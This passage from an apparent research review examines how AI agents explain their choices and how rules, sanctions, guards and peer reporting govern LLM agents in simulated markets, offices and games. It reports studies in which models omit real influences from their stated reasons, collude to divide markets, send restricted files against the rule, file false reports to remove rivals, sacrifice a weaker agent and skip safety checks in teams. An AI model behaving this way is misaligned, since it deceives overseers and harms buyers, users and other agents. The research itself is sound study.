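Earlier surveys did include valuings. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of the coffee choice. Of the two ranked highest, one compared the options concretely and the other combined a valuing with beliefs. In Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, a phone assistant buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Its valuing was that the bus was quickest and speed probably mattered most to the user. Including a valuing multiplied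 the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for desires. People like to hear why an option was better, but these rankings do not show that they understood the assistant better.

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, simulated 200 software agents that decide whether to wear a mask during a pandemic and give reasons for their choice to the agents they meet. Half of the agents value only health, and the other half value only the freedom to follow their own preferences. An agent that receives a reason adds the new information to its beliefs and accepts the reason if its own rules could then lead to the same choice.

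Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies of agents. In the first, agents share everything they know about their situation. In the second, they share the rules behind their decisions. In the third, they share those rules but leave out private facts unrelated to either agent's values. For example, Bella dislikes masks because they give her eczema, but she says only that the office is safe when talking to a colleague who shares her concern for health.

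| What agents share | Reasons accepted | Average payoff, from -3 to 3 | Private information kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 58% | 0.59 | 0% |
| Decision rules | 58% | 0.62 | Almost 0% |
| Decision rules filtered by values | 60% | 0.70 | 25% |

The filter protected privacy without making reasons less acceptable, but the gain in acceptance was only two percentage points. Agents with the filter also became more willing to depart from their own goals after others rejected their reasons, which may explain part of the higher payoff. The simulation let agents identify one another's values, which strangers in an open system usually can't do.

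Bella's answer shows a drawback of choosing reasons to suit the recipient. It satisfies her colleague but omits part of what made her leave the mask off. An auditor who wanted to know how she decided would need the full account.

### Reasons that language models state

A language-model agent can describe its values fluently, but it has no readable goal tree that researchers could check the description against. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not influence it. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons, so they have to test for both faults indirectly.

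Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, assume that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Five other models tried to predict the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The measure is:

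gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 30%, because the error rate falls from 30% to 21%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. Models' explanations of their own answers were also about 2 to 4 percentage points more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

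The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. A reader who saw only the first answer would have thought the principle decided the case. Among the larger and proprietary models with reported figures, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

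Explanations can also leave out an influence that the model noticed. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. The 12 models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought, the step-by-step text they write before answering, in 40% to 90% of these cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. In an open system, other agents and the host often see only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because Young also found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

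Other experiments changed the reasoning, or the facts it cites, to see whether the decision would change too. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent working from its own reasoning moved a locked file in 4 cases. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text written for an unlocked file, the agent moved the locked file in 39. Written reasoning can therefore change what an agent does, even if it leaves out what led the model to reason that way.

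The evidence for short reasons given after a choice is weaker. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models which option they had ruled out and what information its description lacked, then added a sentence supplying that information. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the description already contained the supposedly missing information.

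Larger models may explain their own behaviour more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose 12 points with each doubling in model size, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among proprietary models. For now, a model's stated values can help a user predict its behaviour, but they don't prove why it acted as it did. Montes and Sierra's claim about explainability therefore doesn't extend to an agent whose only value system is a list in its prompt.

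The same problem affects plans to store models' reasoning for later audits. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that models can follow social biases without recording them in their chains of thought, so even a complete archive might omit what an auditor was looking for.

### What a published rule explains

A host that uses norms can publish the rules, the penalties and a log of how it applied them. If two sellers hid the same defect and only one paid a fine, an outsider can find the discrepancy without knowing how either seller's agent works. The log must cover cases the host excused as well as those it punished, and the outsider needs a way to check that the entries are true.

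Explicit rules also let a program work out what someone would have to change to get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high but didn't mention the home. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the authority would refuse it again.

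Arunkumar tested whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. When a refusal has several reasons, naming one is enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others. Arunkumar converted seven real rule systems, for software access and US benefits, into programs and checked every possible case. In six of the systems, no single reason was enough for at least 95% of the refusals that had two or more reasons. These figures weight every combination of facts equally, so they don't measure how often real applicants face the problem.

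Twenty language models then explained sample refusals. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully covered one correct reason still did not show the person a way to succeed. The strongest models showed a way to succeed in 92% to 99% of these refusals, but most models that reasoned before answering fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons. Arunkumar recommends generating explanations from the rules. The phone market could do this by listing every reason for blocking a seller's advertisement.

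The reason for a published rule is not always clear from the rule itself. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, mention a rule that stops doctors from sharing medical records without the patient's consent. Its purpose, privacy, is easy to recognise. The individual tax rates that Montes and Sierra's search produced are much harder to justify, because the designer may be able to point only to the score of the whole set of norms. Shapley values show which norms contribute most to that score, but they do not justify a particular rate.

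Norms chosen from a list are easier to justify, because the designer can name the values each norm supports and their weights. In the example about rubbish, the program chose the duty to clean up because civility had more weight than timeliness. Someone who disagrees can challenge the weight or the judgement behind it.

We also can't tell from a rule alone why an agent obeyed it. Like the train passengers who wear masks, a seller who discloses a cracked screen may believe in the rule or only fear a fine, and the host's records look the same in both cases. An agent with open, symbolic reasoning could show whether it acted on a value or to avoid the fine.

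### Which audience each approach serves

The table compares the approaches for four audiences. The "user" is the person an agent works for, and an "affected person" is anyone else its decisions affect.

| Audience | Typical question | Values in the agent's reasoning | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Why did my agent do this? | Good if the reasoning is symbolic; less reliable with a language model | Explain which options the rules excluded, but not the choice among the rest |
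| Host | Did this agent break a rule, and is it likely to do so again? | Weak, because the host can't verify the reasons of agents it didn't build | Good on past violations; weak on motives |
| Regulator | Do the rules serve their purpose, and does the host apply them evenly? | Weak unless owners open their agents to inspection | Good on even treatment; variable on purpose |
| Affected person | Why did this happen to me, and what can I change? | Helpful if the agent gives its real reasons | Good for decisions under the rules, if the explanation covers every ground |

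Value-based reasoning is most useful to users because they can often get access to their own agent and correct its priorities. If the phone assistant bought a bus ticket because it assumed that speed mattered most, its user can tell it that exercise matters more. A regulator has less use for one agent's account of one decision because it needs to compare many cases, which is easier with public rules and a complete log.

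People affected by an agent's decision may need both the norms and the agent's own account to understand it. Suppose a seller's agent refuses to deal with a particular buyer, and no market rule forbids this. The norms then show only that the refusal was allowed, so the buyer has to rely on the agent's account of why it refused. The host could require agents to give a reason for each refusal, and could check a factual claim such as a history of late payments. But without access to the agent, the host could not tell whether the late payments were the real reason.

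## Experiments on rules and enforcement with language-model agents

A host that cannot check an agent's stated reasons can still measure whether rules change what the agent does. Several groups tested this in 2026 by putting language models in simulated markets, offices and fisheries, varying the rules, and measuring the results.

None of these experiments directly compares norms with value-based reasoning. Where they include an alternative to enforcement, it is usually a prompt with instructions on what not to do. The experiments don't require a model to weigh values against one another, as value-based reasoning does. The models also keep whatever values their developers trained into them, even in runs without rules. A direct test would give one group of agents an explicit ranking of values, impose norms on another, and judge both by the same outcomes.

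### Collusion in a market with two firms

Pierucci and colleagues proposed public rules for agents whose training cannot guarantee good behaviour. In a second paper, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In each round, they decide how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fall as total output rises. The first product costs one firm $40 a unit and the other $50, and the costs are reversed for the second. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and keep notes.

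Firms in this position can collude by dividing the market. Each makes mostly its cheaper product and leaves the other product to its rival. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that language models do this without any instruction to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran three versions of the market:

- With no rule, the prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- With a written prohibition, the prompt also forbids collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that someone may be monitoring the firm. Nothing happens to a firm that ignores it.
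- With a governance graph, programs watch the market and apply escalating sanctions.

A governance graph is a public list of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. Here a firm can be active, warned, fined or suspended, and it can return to active if its behaviour improves. One program, the Oracle, checks the public market data for signs of collusion, such as one firm specialising in or dominating a product. A second program, the Controller, applies the consequences. It can make only the moves listed in the graph, and it records each one in a log that can be added to but not altered.

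Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. A firm whose behaviour improves for two rounds earns a credit that can lower its fine by one level.

### When a sanction is large enough

As with any fine, the expected sanction has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. For collusion, this deterrence condition is

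*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding.

In the original market, each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. At the competitive equilibrium, where each firm's output is its best response to the other's, a firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market completely and each makes 60 units of only its cheaper product, each earns $1,800, which is $356 more. The lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630, so it deters collusion if the chance of being fined is at least 356 ÷ 630, or about 57%. At the 75% rate, a chance of about 26% is enough.

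The effect of a fine also depends on how it is calculated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses a model by the economist Harrington in which fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel eventually charges. A fixed fine costs the same whether the cartel overcharges a little or a lot, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to charge less. In the model, damages that grow with the harm to buyers do lower the price. The fines in the governance graph rise with profit, but they also take profit the firm would have earned without colluding.

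### What the sanctions changed

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each version 90 times, with 15 runs for each of six model configurations. Both firms used the same model in three configurations and different models in the other three. The collusion level ranges from 0 to 4, where 3 is strong and 4 is severe.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
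| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The governance graph reduced the average level in all six configurations. The written prohibition had mixed effects. The average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the runs with sanctions, the first took effect around the fifth round on average. Agents that had worked out the deterrence condition in advance would seldom have needed punishing, so these agents seem to have learned from warnings and penalties during the runs. This is a weaker form of deterrence because some harm happens before the agents are deterred.

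The main difficulty is that the sanctions target the same measures used to score the result. The collusion level combines how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, and the Oracle penalises both. The experiment therefore shows that the system reduced the behaviour it was built to punish, but it provides weaker evidence about the harm that makes collusion wrong, which is higher prices for buyers.

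Prices can be lower in a divided market than in a competitive one. At the competitive equilibrium, about 64% of a firm's output is its cheaper product, and a run counts as severe collusion once that share passes roughly 84%. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the models in the 2024 experiment often settled on a split of about 80 units to 5, which would count as severe. But if both firms did this, they would make 85 units of each product, compared with 73 at the competitive equilibrium, and the price would be $57.50 instead of $63.33, so buyers would be better off. The paper's profit figures do not settle whether dividing the market hurt buyers, because its measure of excess profit appears to compare a whole run with a single competitive round.

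The experiment also does not separate the effect of fines from that of notices. In every round, each firm under the governance graph received a notice giving its own standing, any penalties and the other firm's standing, along with advice to diversify across products. The written prohibition never changed and gave no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeated, specific advice. To test this, researchers would need to run the market with notices but no fines, and again with fines but no advice.

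A written instruction can have a large effect in a different market. In one simulation in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, pushed prices below the competitive equilibrium and close to cost. The low prices are good for buyers in the short run, but they suggest that the agents overreacted to the instruction instead of competing normally.

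### An instruction that agents followed

The clearest success for a written rule comes from the POLIS research programme. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a planning agent that must complete a task on a restricted file belonging to its own organisation. The agent can use an internal specialist or send the file to a specialist at another organisation, but sending it out is forbidden without approval or an authorised change to the file. Using the external specialist is always worth 10 points, while using the internal one is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the scenario. Asking for approval to use the external specialist is worth 9.

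Four models each went through 96 scenarios under each of six conditions, giving 384 episodes per condition. In the last two conditions, a program called a guard checks each action against a permission and blocks any action the permission does not allow. Blocking actions this way is regimentation, whereas the fines in the two-firm market are enforcement.

| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
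|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Brief instruction | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission and authorised changes to it | 0 | 95.6% |

Without a rule, violations rose from 0% to about 21% as the value of the internal option fell from 10 to 2. The detailed instruction eliminated violations at every value. It specifies that a better external specialist does not justify sending the file and that ordinary changes to the file do not lift the restriction. It also specifies what the agent should do instead.

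The first guard worked as specified but failed because it relied on an incomplete record, which lacked the file's current permission. All 22 violations happened in scenarios that Abdullah X designed so that this permission could differ from the original one. The second guard had that information and let no violations through. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the violations and Mistral Small 4 for the remaining four, while the other two models had none.

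The two zeros in the table have different causes. Agents with the detailed instruction never attempted a forbidden action. Agents under the second guard attempted a forbidden action in 51 episodes, and the guard stopped them each time. It then let the agent try something else, and 44 of those episodes still ended in a completed task. Unlike the instruction, the guard doesn't depend on the agent's obedience, only on the host having a reliable record and control over what the agent can do.

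Zero violations in 384 episodes are also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. In a separate test with reworded tasks, agents with the detailed instruction broke the rule in 1.7% of episodes, and agents under the second guard still never did.

These figures do not show whether instructions or guards work better. The detailed instruction told the agent that ordinary changes leave the restriction in place, but agents under the first guard were told only that the guard checked the current permission. A fair comparison would give both groups the same information. Abdullah X makes this point and plans a study that varies the parts separately. Only the planning agent is a language model that makes decisions. The specialists complete the task automatically, so these episodes provide little evidence about how several agents affect one another.

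### Why a prohibition worked in one study and not the other

Agents had much less incentive to break the rule in POLIS. An agent could earn 9 points by asking for approval and 10 by breaking the rule, so it gave up at most 1 point by obeying. By comparison, the figures above show that dividing the market raises a firm's profit by about 25% in every round.

The forbidden act was also easier to recognise in POLIS. Sending a file to another organisation is a single action that the agent can check against the rule beforehand. Market division develops over many rounds, and a firm that makes more of its cheaper product each time may never reach a point where it clearly breaks the rule. The POLIS instruction also listed the permitted alternatives. The market notice prohibited firms from specialising or restricting output, but it also instructed them to set quantities that maximised their own profit.

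Finally, the planning agent had no rival. A firm that gives up a profitable position has to consider what its competitor will do, and it learns from repeated rounds which strategies are profitable. The two studies also used different models. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The results suggest that an instruction is most likely to be enough when the forbidden act is easy to identify and a permitted option is almost as good.

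In both studies the researchers controlled everything the agent read. The host of an open system can't do that, because owners write their agents' prompts.

### What a rule reveals

Rules can also change behaviour through the information they contain. In a second POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power and each requested an amount, with an automatic cap of 30 units per agent. When the agents could not see the cap, those that needed less than 30 almost never requested exactly 30. When Abdullah X revealed the number, some of them did. Among agents told to maximise total welfare, such requests rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced them to zero. The effect is small, but the cap was the same throughout, so the change came from seeing it.

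In the same experiment, with no cap, groups using GPT-4.1 Mini achieved 99.7% of the possible welfare when each agent pursued its own payoff, but only 82.5% when each aimed at everyone's welfare. Some agents reasoned that concern for total welfare justified requesting more than their own task needed. Abdullah X found this after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. It still matters to anyone planning to give agents a value such as the common good, because an agent also has to understand which of its actions serve that value.

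Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, found that the wording of a rule had a much larger effect. In the game, three agents with unequal resources must together contribute enough to reach a target. If they fall short, a rule determines which of them the game eliminates. Chen tested five such rules with seven models in 33,924 games, keeping everything else the same. Switching from the safest rule to the most dangerous one raised the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

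One rule eliminates the poorest agent, so the other two can withhold contributions and let it be eliminated even when they could easily have met the target. Chen then tested GPT-5.1 in a single-round version of the game, varying only whether the text named the agent that would bear the loss. Naming the agent raised the share of games in which the others sacrificed it from 22% to 81%, although the payoffs were identical. In repeated games, leaving out the name only delayed the sacrifice, because the agents inferred the rule from which agents were eliminated.

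No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the other models. The best norms therefore depend on which agents take part, as Montes and Sierra expected. This is true even of rules that the system carries out automatically, because agents anticipate them and choose how to act.

### When agents report one another

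The host of a large platform can't watch everything, so it may ask agents to report violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested this in three simulated settings: marketing agents that compete for attention on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing firms that share a lake. Each setting has written norms based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. A report can lead to an agent's removal, after which it earns nothing.

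Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of these on harmful advice and insecure computer code unrelated to the simulations. They prompted the others to win at all costs, in some cases adding a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports. The other half had matching training on good advice and secure code, or a friendly prompt.

In the simplest system, any report removes its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the models with harmful training soon filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as violators. In the fishing setting, the same models mostly reported truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this is because a firm that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it.

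They then compared four improvements:

- Checked reports. A small language model examines each report and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation.
- Penalties for reporters. The same check applies, and an agent whose report fails it is itself removed.
- Reliability scores. Reports from agents with a good record count for more, and the host checks a target only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
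- Reliability scores with escalating penalties. Each further false report lowers the score by more than the last.

The basic reliability score is

reliability = (2 + accurate reports) ÷ (3 + accurate reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3, and a single report with that weight triggers a check. An agent with four accurate and four false reports has a score of 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55, which is not much lower. In the escalating version, the first false report counts as *k*, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on. If *k* is 3, four false reports count as 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 = 30, and the same agent's score is 6 ÷ 37, or 0.16. Five reports of that weight would then be needed to trigger a check.

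The next table shows how well each system distinguished violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 means violators were roughly twice as likely to be removed. The first three columns are for bad actors with harmful training. The last column gives each system's lowest score across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
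|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked reports | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Penalties for reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to misuse the system, because those agents filed many false reports, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake. A host that doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect would do better with escalating scores. In 8 of the 12 combinations, escalating scores also required less checking than the system that checks every report.

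Ye and Steinhardt's results support norms in one respect, since the host judges agents only by their reports and visible conduct. However, the escalating system never removes an agent for filing false reports. It relies on other agents to report violators accurately, and agents with good training or a friendly prompt did so most consistently. The main experiments always had equal numbers of good and bad agents, so they do not show how few honest reporters the system needs. The checking model could also be a weak point, as Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it.

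### Making cooperation pay

Another option is to change the game so that selfish agents gain by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, call this approach "morality-agnostic", because it works without changing what agents care about. They had six language models play four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player gains by defecting. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. The researchers added one of these arrangements at a time:

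- Repetition. The same players meet again and remember what happened.
- Reputation. Players meet new partners each round but can see how those partners behaved before. In a longer version, they can also see how the partners' earlier partners behaved.
- Mediation. Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts. Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

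In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, defecting on a cooperator leaves 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating is also better when the other player defects, since the payment of 2 exceeds the 1 from mutual defection.

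Repetition can have the same effect without any payments. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate receive an average of 10 each. A player who defects at once, and whose partner then defects forever, receives 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round. With four later rounds on average, that player's average total is 7.

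Tewolde and colleagues proved that if all players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, then each arrangement has an equilibrium that achieves that outcome. For repetition and reputation, the result requires that another round be likely enough, and the proof for reputation uses the longer history. Worse equilibria can still exist, including universal defection, so experiments were needed to determine which equilibrium the models would reach.

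In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The second column gives simulated results for when users keep switching to whichever models earn the most.

| Arrangement | Average score | After users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation with longer history | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
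| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement to encourage cooperation, all the recent models defected almost every time. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and it lost users to models that exploited it. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, competition between models instead made cooperation more common. This partly answers the worry that owners will always prefer selfish agents, because owners who choose the most profitable model will choose a cooperative one if the rules make cooperation profitable.

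Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* against treating the scores as a ranking of types of arrangement, because the experiments tested only one or two versions of each type. The reputation system they used, for example, gave players no shared standard for judging one another's history.

The games also favoured contracts by letting players write one about any action and assuming that the payments would be made. Huang and colleagues' theorem about incomplete rules concerns cases where this isn't possible. Less capable models struggled, and GPT-4o scored only 0.45 with contracts.

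Cooperation among agents is not always good for other people. Two firms that divide a market are cooperating, for example, and repeated interaction makes this easier. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that their arrangements could also support collusion. A host that adds such an arrangement must still decide whose welfare counts.

### Well-trained agents that leave safety to others

The last experiment comes closer to testing values inside the agents, although these values come from training rather than an explicit value order. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude model with teams of agents all running on that model. The agents in a team had no conflicting goals, and the developer had trained them all to behave well. If good values in each agent were enough, a team should make roughly the same choices as one agent.

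In one task, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They are given two targets, which are to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The budget allows only 14 treatments, which would miss at least half of the cases, so the agents have to choose between the targets.

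Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers. Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

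Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours were not assigned at random, so the analysis does not prove that they caused the gap. They explained only about 16% of the gap in the news task.

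Several natural remedies did not reliably help, including a group chat, having agents review one another's work, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Teams did best when one programmer was appointed safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it worked for most models but closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

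The safety lead's duty is a prescriptive norm, although no sanction backs it. The model would probably have checked the program when working alone, and the norm makes clear that checking is still its job in a team. This is some evidence that rules and trained values work better together, at least for Claude models, the only ones that Srinivasan and colleagues tested. An organisation that runs its own team can easily assign such a role. The host of an open system cannot reorganise other people's teams, but it could require each owner to name one agent that is responsible for the safety of the whole team's work.
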